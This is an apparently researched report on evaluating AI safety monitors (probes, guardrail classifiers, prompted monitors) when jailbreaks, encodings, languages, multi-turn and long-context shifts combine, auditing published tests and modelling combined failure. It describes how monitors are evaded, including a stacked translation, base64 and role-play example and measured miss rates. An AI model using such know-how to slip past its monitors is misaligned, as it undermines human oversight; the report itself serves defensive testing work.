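# Testing AI safety monitors under combined distribution shifts

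## Safety monitors, distribution shifts and tests of one shift at a time

A safety monitor is a system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags those it classifies as harmful. Companies that offer large language models run monitors alongside them because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The model may comply with a request that the monitor then catches, or refuse one that the monitor misses, so test results for the monitor alone do not show how well the model or the deployed system containing both would perform.

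Developers build a monitor on one set of data and then run it on whatever users send, which differs from that data. Most published tests examine one kind of difference at a time, with separate cases for jailbreaks, foreign languages and long conversations. Real misuse can combine several of these at once, and the separate results may or may not predict how the monitor handles the combination.

### Kinds of monitor

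A trained text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples to output a harm score instead of prose. Its effectiveness depends heavily on which text it reads. An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads only the model's answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used one of each in an earlier system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both. They defeated the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking material, and the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000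 against the new one, about half the rate. It is plausible that reading both texts together helps, although the counts are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

A prompted language model can act as a monitor without extra training. The operator gives a general-purpose model a written policy and a conversation, uses its reply as the verdict, and can change the policy by rewriting a paragraph. However, running a second large model over everything the first one does takes a lot of compute, and the prompted model can be less accurate than a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers an open model that reasons about a policy supplied to it, found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues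 (2026) reduced the compute needed by asking the protected model itself, right after each response, whether the conversation looked harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% measures agreement between two monitors, and only indirectly how much harm either one catches.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. A linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues put on a 27-billion-parameter model used about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Each probe is specific to one model,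 however. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for every model because activation patterns differ between models.

Probes and prompted models have different strengths. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and tested it on long records of an AI agent at work. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a prompted model, Kimi K3, detected 72.7%. On short, isolated requests, however, the prompted models separated harmful from benign better than the probe did at low false positive rates. *Prompted probing* combines the two methods by asking the model a question and then reading its activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends it where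 computing power allows.

Operators often combine a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more, in a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which a probe scores every request against two thresholds. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one are flagged, and a prompted language model decides the uncertain ones in between. Anthropic's cascade has one threshold. Exchanges that the probe scores above it go to a trained classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether they are flagged. In a month's trial on live traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra has the easier task of detecting whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a second model judges whether it is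 harmful. In all three designs, a harmful request that the first stage clears never reaches the better monitor.

### From a score to a flag

Suppose a user asks how to reset the password on a home router. The protected model processes the request, and a probe turns the resulting activations into a raw score, which a standard function converts to a number between 0 and 1, say 0.31. The operator has set the monitor to flag scores above a threshold of 0.80, so it doesn't flag this request and the user gets the answer. If the score had been 0.85, the operator's system might have blocked the answer, held it for a second check or queued the conversation for human review. In general, the monitor flags a request if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X is the activations, f is the probe, b is a constant learned in training, σ is the standard function and τ is the threshold.

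Developers choose τ by measuring errors on data with known labels. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Developers have commercial reasons to avoid false alarms. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no visible connection to cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

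The usual measures are easiest to define on an invented test of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, here 80%, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases it wrongly flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Most flags in this test are correct (80 out of 90), but most would be false in live traffic, where harm is rare. At the same rates, a million conversations of which 100 are harmful would produce 80 correct flags and 9,999 false ones.

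Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so recall means little when reported without the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one benign case in which the harmful case has the higher score, with ties counted as half. This test has 100,000 such pairs, so a count of 97,000 gives an AUROC of 0.97. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5.

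AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high when a monitor fails. If a change in the inputs lowers all 1,100 scores by the same amount, every pair keeps its order and AUROC stays at 0.97, but recall at the old threshold might drop from 80% to 45%. Recall can also mislead. If a change makes the scores unrelated to harm, a monitor that still flags 30 of the 100 harmful cases will also flag about 300 of the 1,000 benign ones, so its 30% recall is no better than flagging cases at random. Both failures occur in practice. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tracked a harmfulness score taken from inside language models and found that, under some input changes, the ranking of cases held up but the threshold no longer worked. Encoding both harmful and benign prompts in base64 or in either of two letter-substitution ciphers lowered AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.52.

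A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per passage. At the same setting, the probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44% of benign conversations but 10.83% of benign passages, because the benign passages included harmless ones from harmful conversations.

### What shifts, and who shifts it

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or calibrated a monitor and the data it meets. The effect can be large. In a 2026 competition on classifying the safety of AI systems' output, the entry *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) included a trained multilingual classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the shifted test data. Six kinds of shift recur in tests of monitors:

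- jailbreak framing, where a story, a role-play or a string of machine-optimised characters surrounds the request;
- language, where the request comes in one that is rare or absent in the training data;
- encoding, where a reversible scheme such as base64 replaces the readable text;
- number of turns, where the request takes shape over several messages, none of them alarming alone;
- context length, where a short harmful passage sits in a very long document or code base;
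- subject domain, where a monitor built for one field, or one style of request within it, meets another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) divides shifts differently, into attack shift, data shift and *model shift*, a change in which model wrote the text under review. It studies language-model judges, which are prompted models that researchers use to grade whether an attack obtained a harmful answer. Under these shifts, the judges often performed close to chance. Prompted monitors work in the same way as judges, so a shift that makes a monitor fail in a test may also make the test's labels unreliable.

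A shift is always relative to a particular monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes 22 texts with suffixes that an algorithm optimised to fool one classifier. These texts lowered that classifier's scores to about 0.01, well within the safe range, but raised scores on classifiers of a different design.

Some shifts arise naturally, without anyone trying to evade the monitor. Users write in Swahili, paste in whole code bases, or take up a new product that attracts a different kind of question. Benign traffic changes along with harmful traffic, so the false positive rate changes too. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign conversations and kept it unchanged. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of a set of benign cybersecurity questions, a tenfold difference.

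Other shifts are introduced by attackers, who choose whatever gets past the monitor. An average over traffic describes natural shifts fairly well, because an operator can estimate how often each one occurs, but it describes attacks badly, because a weakness that appears in one message in a million today may appear in every message from someone who has discovered it. The same change can belong to either group. Most people who write in Swahili do so because they speak it, but a few may do so because they have noticed that the monitor works poorly in Swahili.

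Suppose someone translates a harmless request for a sourdough bread recipe into Swahili, encodes the translation in base64, and places the encoded string in a role-play in which a baker's apprentice must read and follow a letter from her master. Each step is an isolated shift when a tester applies it alone and holds everything else at baseline, and the three together are a combined shift. A monitor for bread recipes might have a recall of 90% on plain requests, 85% on translated ones, 80% on encoded ones and 75% on those in a role-play. Adding up the three losses would give an estimate of 60% for its recall on the combined shift, and taking the worst single result would give 75%. The four measurements don't rule out a recall of zero, because none of them was made with all three shifts applied together.

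When a request is translated into Swahili and then encoded, the result contains no Swahili words. A text classifier's 85% score on translated requests depended on reading Swahili, so it may not predict how well the classifier does on the encoded request. A probe might do better if the protected model decodes the text internally.

### Why tests change one thing at a time

Testers have good reasons to test one shift at a time, and the most obvious is that testing combinations takes many more cases. Suppose there are six shifts, each either present or absent. Testing a baseline and each shift alone takes 7 cells, where a cell is one combination of settings with its own set of cases. Testing every combination takes 64 cells. At 1,100 cases per cell, that is 7,700 cases against 70,400. Real shifts also have more than two settings. For example, ten languages and twenty jailbreaks need 30 isolated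 conditions but 200 pairings.

The better scientific reason for testing one shift at a time is that it helps show which shift caused a failure. If recall collapses on the apprentice's letter, the developer does not know whether to collect Swahili data, add a decoder or train on role-plays. Even a test of a single shift can leave the cause unclear. Alfano and colleagues found that detection weakened as more text came before a passage. Although they limited the comparison to one source of data, they did not attribute the drop to length alone, because the content of long conversations also differed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) addresses the same concern, but for protected models rather than monitors. It argues that a single jailbreak success rate combines several causes, including the model's general robustness, the difficulty of the prompt and how well the model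 handles the language. Its statistical model separates these causes using 1.9 million responses in ten languages.

Testing one shift at a time is also convenient. Public benchmarks already exist for jailbreaks and for multilingual requests, and a developer can run them in an afternoon. The evaluation of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), an open monitor, is typical. It uses public datasets to test basic safety classification, multilingual robustness, resistance to attacks and recognition of safe content as four separate dimensions. Different people made each dataset, and they had no reason to translate jailbreaks from someone else's.

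Applying results from single-shift tests to combinations requires assuming that each shift reduces a monitor's performance by the same amount whether or not the others are present. Statisticians call a departure from this assumption an interaction. People often make the assumption without stating it, when they believe that a monitor that passes every separate test is robust in general. It can fail in either direction. Two shifts may defeat the monitor on the same difficult cases, so that their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Or one shift may remove the cue that let the monitor cope with the other, as base64 encoding hides the Swahili words, so that the combined effect is larger.

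Evidence from protected models gives little reason to accept the assumption without testing it. Jailbreak evaluations usually report one attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains real help, with the model in its default state. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied that state while holding the attack fixed, across seven models and three attacks. The success rate rose substantially in some states and fell in others. The language study needed a separate term for safety gaps that appear only for particular prompts in particular languages. A test of either factor alone would average these gaps away.

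## Which combinations published monitor tests leave out

A grid can show which combinations an evaluation covers. The rows are one kind of shift, the columns are another, and each test set goes in the cell that matches it. An empty cell is a combination that the evaluators did not measure. Finding these gaps usually requires reading the dataset descriptions, because a results table lists only the tests that someone ran.

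For each filled cell, an auditor should also note the number of cases, whether the harmful requests are the same as in the neighbouring cells, and whether the developers used similar cases to train the monitor or set its threshold. Each cell also needs benign prompts that have undergone the same shift.

### A worked audit: probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They varied the structure of the attacks (a short prompt, a conversation over several turns or a very long context) and their presentation (plain, an existing jailbreak or a rewrite from automated red teaming, in which a language model plays the attacker). This gives nine combinations. The figures below are miss rates, first for the probe the researchers selected for further experiments and then for a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens.

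| | Plain request | Existing jailbreak | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 8.58% / 13.69% | 2.41% / 70.48% | 42.46% / 47.56% |
| Several turns | 26.25% / 63.32% | not tested | not tested |
| Long context | 3.03% / 99.13% | not tested | not tested |

The study has results for only five cells, the baseline and four isolated shifts, so it contains no combined shifts. The data would have allowed some. The existing jailbreaks are functions that transform text, for example by adding a machine-optimised suffix. The researchers ran them on the short attacks and could also have run them on the requests inside the long prompts.

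How the researchers built each set affects what its number means. For the red-teaming cell, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a narrative, so 8.58% and 42.46% are the results for the same requests before and after rewriting. The long-context attacks used different requests, so the fall from 8.58% to 3.03% doesn't show that length makes attacks easier to catch. That cell also combines attacks that place the harmful request before the surrounding code, after it, or just ahead of the last code repository. Multi-turn attacks were not entirely new to the probes, because the training data included 41 of them alongside 1,928 short attacks. The researchers set the thresholds using only short prompts.

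A test set's label can also mislead readers. The researchers call the red-teaming set adaptive, but each case is a single rewrite. They had tried giving the attacking model up to ten attempts with feedback, but found that repeating the first attempt independently worked better. A single rewrite both got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer from the model 20% of the time, or 26% after the researchers optimised the attacker's instructions. These rates depend on both the monitor and the model, whereas the miss rates in the table describe the monitor alone.

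The two probes fail in different cases because they combine token scores differently. The linear probe averages them, so one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the result. The selected probe scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so a harmful sentence counts as much in a long document as in a short one. It is unclear how the selected probe would handle a red-teamed request in a long context. The narrative might hide the request just as well as in a short context, or the surrounding code might push the score over the threshold by accident.

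The benign half of the grid also has gaps. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short everyday prompts and 1.23% of long ones. On benign cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, which the researchers call hard negatives, it flagged 6.71% of short prompts and 11.48% of multi-turn conversations. The researchers tested no long hard negatives and no multi-turn everyday conversations. They also didn't apply the jailbreaks or the rewriting to any benign prompts, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the 2.41% miss rate on existing jailbreaks. The results therefore don't show whether the probe recognises harmful requests inside jailbreaks or flags jailbreaks whatever they contain. Another probe in the study missed none of the long-context attacks but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

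### Why the weighted error can't fill the gaps

Kramár and colleagues rank their monitors by one number, a weighted average of the error rates on the nine test sets (five of attacks, four of benign prompts):

E = (Σ wᵢeᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the error rate on test set i and wᵢ is its weight. The stated weights are 5 for each miss rate, 2 for each false positive rate on hard negatives, and 50 for each false positive rate on everyday traffic. The selected probe's five miss rates add up to 82.73, its two hard-negative rates to 18.19, and its two everyday rates to 1.93, all in percentage points. The weighted error is therefore (5 × 82.73 + 2 × 18.19 + 50 × 1.93) / 129, or 4.24%.

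Kramár and colleagues report a figure of 2.64%. This figure and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the linear probes fit a weight of 2 on each miss rate instead of the stated 5. The difference changes the ranking. In the published results, the averaging linear probe (6.18%) does better than a linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average (8.63%). With the stated weights, the averaging probe does worse, at 12.31% compared with 8.45%.

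An untested cell appears in neither sum, so it effectively has a weight of zero, whatever the other weights are. Suppose the researchers added the four missing attack cells at a weight of 5 each. The selected probe's error would then range from 3.7% if it caught every attack in them to 17.1% if it missed every one, and the published results don't show where in that range it would fall.

The average also hides differences among the cells that do have results. A probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated program search, had a printed error of 2.53%, almost the same as the selected probe's, and the researchers' resampling test could not distinguish the two. But the AlphaEvolve probe missed 11.28% of the existing jailbreaks, compared with 2.41% for the selected probe, and 27.61% of the red-teamed attacks, compared with 42.46%. The better choice therefore depends on which kind of attack worries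 an operator more. In an appendix, the researchers lowered the stated weight on misses from 5 to 1 and chose thresholds again. The selected probe's printed error fell to 0.88%, while its miss rate rose in all five attack sets, reaching 69.61% on red teaming.

### Guardrail models and the pairings nobody tried

Guardrail models are trained text classifiers that developers publish for use as monitors. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 monitors, made up of 13 guardrail models and one general-purpose model with two different prompts. They altered 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts in eight ways. Four alterations, which they call mutations, change the wording or spelling of the request: typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers, and veiled expressions such as euphemisms. The other four are attacks that people devised against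 protected models: jailbreak templates, nested fictional scenes, code-completion tasks containing an encrypted request, and machine-optimised suffixes.

Bassani and Sanchez tested none of the 16 combinations of a mutation and an attack. For example, they never put a misspelled or euphemistic request inside a jailbreak template. Users can easily produce such a combination by copying a template from a forum and misspelling a word in their request.

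The benign half of their test is much better than the Gemini study's, because they applied nearly all the alterations to the safe prompts too. The results for two of the monitors, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, show why this matters. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when they counted.

| Alteration | Llama Guard: missed | Llama Guard: false positives | Granite Guardian: missed | Granite Guardian: false positives |
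|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Look-alike characters in keywords | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 74% | 3% | 21% | 74% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates (average of 84) | 10% | 8% | 0% | 45% |

Granite Guardian had perfect recall on look-alike characters because it flagged almost everything written in them. On the letter-substitution cipher, it flagged 79% of unsafe prompts and 74% of safe ones, so its verdict depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. If a combined test reported only misses, such a monitor would score well in every cell containing such an alteration.

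The code-completion attack both encrypts the request and wraps it in a programming task. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 87% of requests when the attacker could choose the best of eight variants for each. Bassani and Sanchez did not test the programming task without encryption or the same encryption without the task, so the result doesn't show whether the combination is any worse than its parts.

Their "best" rows also test one alteration at a time, though they could be mistaken for combined tests. An attacker tries every variant of one alteration on a request and succeeds if any variant works. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of requests averaged over the 84 jailbreak templates, but each of the 100 requests got past it with at least one template. The difference measures the benefit of having many attempts, each of which used only one template.

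Even a combination that has been tested may have been tested with only one wording of an attack. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the nested-fiction template while keeping its logic. Granite Guardian 3 2B had missed none of the requests in the original version, even when the attacker could choose the scene, but missed 98% in the new one. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that its developers had trained it on the original attack or something similar. Their study tested monitors alone, using only English and a small set of blatantly unsafe prompts, and they warn against treating the good results as evidence of general robustness.

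*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. This study is harder to audit because it sorts prompts into a list of categories, 21 according to the text and 12 according to the figure captions, and one category can mix several properties. For instance, the ten prompts labelled "complex adversarial" contain embedded jailbreaks and several steps. The counts for the five sources of prompts also add up to 1,545, which is 100 too many, so an outsider can't work out exactly how many prompts tested each combination. Even so, the study clearly leaves out any combination with another language or a longer conversation, because every prompt was in English and was a single turn.

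Young did run one fully crossed experiment, in which five of the guardrails classified all 1,445 prompts under each of seven instruction templates, for 35 combinations. Accuracy varied across templates by 1.0 percentage point for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. Young gives a single accuracy for each combination, but could have used the same data to show whether a template hurt detection mainly on jailbreaks or on plain requests, without further runs. An auditor who finds a combination with no published result should ask whether the evaluators already have the data for it.

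The results for a combination may also need a category for responses that are neither a hit nor a miss. Two of Young's guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%.

### Test sets that change several things at once

Some studies expose monitors to several changes at once but don't record which ones. Young wrote 145 new prompts and compared guardrails' accuracy on them with their accuracy on public prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%. The new prompts relied on professional settings such as corporate security work or academic research. The corporate prompts had a miss rate of 87.3% across all ten guardrails.

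Young considers it possible that the fall occurred because guardrails had memorised public benchmarks. However, the new prompts also differed from the public ones in framing, explicitness and authorship, and Young wrote them expecting them to succeed. There were only 28 corporate prompts. A fairer test of memorisation would also put familiar requests in new corporate settings and new requests in familiar jailbreaks, so that it covered all four combinations.

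Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found an even larger drop in performance for activation probes. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They summarize the drop on other datasets as 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their detailed results accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on two sets of harmful prompts and by 4 to 21 points on a benign set. Accuracy on a purely harmful set is the same as recall, so the probes had mostly stopped flagging harmful prompts. One probe on Gemma 3 27B went from 99.4% accuracy to catching none of the prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

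Swapping one dataset for another changes topic, phrasing, length and source together, so Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which the probes depended on. They replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content and kept the grammar. Probes trained on the originals correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the new prompts to remove the commanding style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned to detect a style of instruction more than harm. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, nearly matching the probes.

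These were simple probes trained on small public datasets, and the size of the collapse depends partly on the measure. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on datasets left out of training. That loss is serious but far from total, although AUROC does not count errors from a poorly set threshold. The paper's own experiments tested prompted probing, which places a short instruction after the user's message, on three open models and 13 benchmarks, with each benchmark left out of training in turn. With one neutral instruction, the average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 0.44 points, but it fell from 83 to 63 on one dataset and rose on others. A leave-one-out test is therefore informative only if the evaluators report each dataset separately, and it still treats each dataset as one indivisible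 shift.

### What developers disclose in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety at release. Cards mix results about the model with results about the whole deployed system, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through that release's card by topic, with separate parts on cybersecurity, safeguards, agentic safety and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). This arrangement allows for combined tests, but a reader has to assemble any grid of combinations from several chapters.

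The clearest crossed test was of a protected model rather than a monitor, but the same design would work for a monitor. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests, both on claude.ai with safety instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and through its programming interface without a system prompt. This covered all four combinations. Anthropic reported that the safety instructions improved the model's handling of both single-turn and multi-turn requests.

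The main public disclosures about monitors and deployed systems tend to be overall judgements. Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, whose classifiers hand requests they detect as cyber-related to a less capable model. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It also said that it had chosen a wider safety margin for the classifiers, which would still block some benign uses, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. An operator can use these statements to judge the overall level of protection, but they do not include a miss rate for combined shifts such as a multi-turn attack in a second language.

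A very high success rate may apply to only one combination of conditions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique mattered because it had prompted US export controls. Spreading the same technique over several turns or translating it into another language would be a different test.

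OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the design of its monitor, including probes and cascades, but an auditor would also need the test conditions. The paper by Kramár and colleagues reports these conditions for Google's probes, and its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. The researchers deserve credit for including enough detail to draw the grid above, because readers could not have seen the same gaps in a less detailed paper.

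### The case for current practice

Testing each shift separately is a good way to locate faults, as the Gemini study shows. A standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over tokens, missed 9.98% of short plain attacks and 87.88% of long-context ones. This pointed to the averaging step, which dilutes a short harmful passage in a long context. The researchers changed how the probe combined its token scores, and the design they selected missed 3.03% of the long-context attacks, even though it was trained without any long examples. If they had tested only jailbreaks in long contexts, they might have spent months collecting more jailbreaks instead of fixing the averaging step.

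Cost is another reason to leave cells empty. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and even their long-context test data did not fit on one machine. Their test set has 17,108 jailbreak cases, and placing each one in 900,000 tokens of code would mean processing about 15 billion tokens. That is a good reason not to test every case, but a random sample of 400 would need 360 million tokens and would estimate the miss rate to within about five percentage points.

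Defenders of current practice can also point to open-ended red teaming, in which human attackers choose their own methods. These attackers translate or encode requests, use role-play and spread requests over many turns, so they may well have tried combinations that no benchmark includes. Some researchers, including the non-profit FAR.AI, also combine attacks deliberately. A developer that pays skilled attackers for thousands of hours may know more about combined shifts than it has published.

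A red-teaming total can't be broken down afterwards unless someone recorded what each attempt contained. For example, Anthropic counted 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, but readers can't tell from that count how many of the queries combined two shifts. Attackers also have little reason to try every combination equally often. If one jailbreak works by itself, they will keep using it, and if nothing works, they may give up before reaching the combination that would have. Finding no serious jailbreak is therefore better evidence about the attacks people tried most than about the combinations they rarely tried.

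Better records would remove much of this difficulty. Red teamers could tag each attempt with its language, encoding, framing, number of turns and length, and the developer could publish the number of attempts and successes for each combination without releasing the prompts. Success rates would still be hard to compare, because red teamers put more effort into some combinations than others, but readers could see which combinations had not been tried.

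## Predicting combined failure from single-shift results

A tester who has only tested each shift separately needs a rule to predict how a monitor will perform under the combined shift. Ecologists have the same problem when they know how many animals a pesticide and a heatwave each kill alone and want to predict how many they would kill together. Drug researchers have it with pairs of medicines. Both fields have developed prediction rules that also apply to monitors, and ecologists have checked several of them against experiments.

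### The prediction rules

Let R₀ be a monitor's baseline recall, R₁ and R₂ its recall under two isolated shifts, and R₁₂ its recall under both at once.

- The worst-shift rule predicts min(R₁, R₂), the lower of the two isolated results. It assumes that the milder shift does no further damage.
- Addition subtracts both losses in percentage points: R₀ − (R₀ − R₁) − (R₀ − R₂), which simplifies to R₁ + R₂ − R₀. The result can be negative, in which case the tester replaces it with zero, as *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* does for impossible predictions about wildlife.
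- Multiplication uses survival ratios, the fraction of baseline recall that remains under each shift: R₀ × (R₁/R₀) × (R₂/R₀), or R₁R₂/R₀.
- Hidden-scale addition converts each recall to a scale without upper or lower limits, adds the effects there and converts the result back: g(R₁₂) = g(R₁) + g(R₂) − g(R₀). On the log-odds scale, g(R) is ln(R/(1 − R)). On the probit scale, g(R) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a fraction R of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.

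The overestimate under any rule is its prediction minus R₁₂. A negative overestimate means that the monitor did better than the rule predicted.

The rules can produce very different predictions. The bread-recipe monitor had a recall of 90% on plain requests and 85%, 80% and 75% under three isolated shifts. For all three shifts together, the worst-shift rule predicts 75%, multiplication 63%, addition 60%, the probit scale 50% and the log-odds scale 46%. If the measured recall were 55%, the worst-shift rule would have overestimated it by 20 points and the log-odds scale would have underestimated it by 9 points.

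The worst-shift, multiplication and addition rules make different assumptions about which cases the shifts affect. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give a formula that covers the first two. If the monitor loses a fraction E₁ of the cases under the stronger shift alone and E₂ under the milder shift alone, the combined loss is E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a case's susceptibilities to the two shifts. When r is 1, the milder shift affects only cases that the stronger one has already lost, which gives the worst-shift rule. When r is 0, the formula gives the multiplication rule.

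Dey and Koops (2021) point out in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* that adding the mortality from each stressor assumes that sensitivities to the stressors are negatively correlated, so that animals sensitive to one are insensitive to the other. They know of no experiments that support this assumption. It is also hard to believe for monitors, because a request that a monitor barely catches in plain English is probably at risk of being missed under any shift.

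All three rules also assume that if the monitor catches a case under each shift alone, it will catch that case under both together. If that were true, and shifts only caused misses, combined recall could never fall below the addition rule's prediction. The next example shows how it can fall lower.

### A threshold model

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmful requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Its recall is then 97.7%. Now suppose that translating a request, putting it in a role-play and misspelling it each lower its score by exactly 1.

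| | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual recall | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Worst-shift prediction | | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Multiplication | | 72.4% | 62.4% |
| Addition | | 70.5% | 57.0% |
| Log-odds scale | | 39.6% | 7.5% |
| Probit scale | | 50.0% | 15.9% |

With two shifts, the worst-shift rule overestimates recall by 34.1 points, multiplication by 22.4 and addition by 20.5. The log-odds scale underestimates recall by 10.4 points. The probit scale is exact because the example uses a normal distribution.

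Each shift subtracts 1 from the underlying score whether or not the others are present, so the shifts do not interact there. Recall falls more with the second shift because more requests start between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. The first shift pushes the requests that started between 0 and 1 below the threshold, which is 13.6% of the total. The second pushes down those that started between 1 and 2, which is 34.1%. The monitor catches this second group under translation alone and under role-play alone, so both isolated tests count these requests as successes, without recording that they lost half or more of their margin above the threshold. No correlation in Vakil and Trappe's formula can produce this result, because a recall of 50% would require an r of about −1.9, and a correlation cannot be lower than −1.

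*Analysis of drug combinations* shows the same problem with a simulation. Two drugs have identical effects, and a dose of 4 of either has an effect of 25%. Addition predicts 50% for the two doses together and multiplication predicts about 43%, so a researcher who observed anything higher would conclude that the drugs strengthen each other. But a dose of 8 of either drug alone has an effect of 91%, so the same reasoning would lead the researcher to conclude that each drug interacts with itself.

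Under the threshold model, a monitor can do very well in isolated tests and still miss most harmful cases when shifts combine. Suppose a stronger monitor has a mean harmful score of 4, and each shift lowers scores by 1.5. Its recall is almost 100% at baseline and 99.4% under any single shift, a drop that would be hard to detect with 100 cases per cell. Recall falls to 84.1% under two shifts and 30.9% under three. Adding the three single-shift losses would predict 98.1% recall under all three.

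Experiments on animals have found something similar. *Predicting the synergy of multiple stress effects* (Liess, Foit and colleagues, 2016) collected 23 pairs of experiments that measured how deadly a pesticide or metal was to aquatic invertebrates, with and without another stress such as a lack of food. The extra stress made the animals up to 10 times as sensitive at the concentration that killed half of them, and up to 100 times as sensitive at the concentration that killed a tenth. Even stresses that caused no measurable deaths by themselves could make the animals considerably more sensitive.

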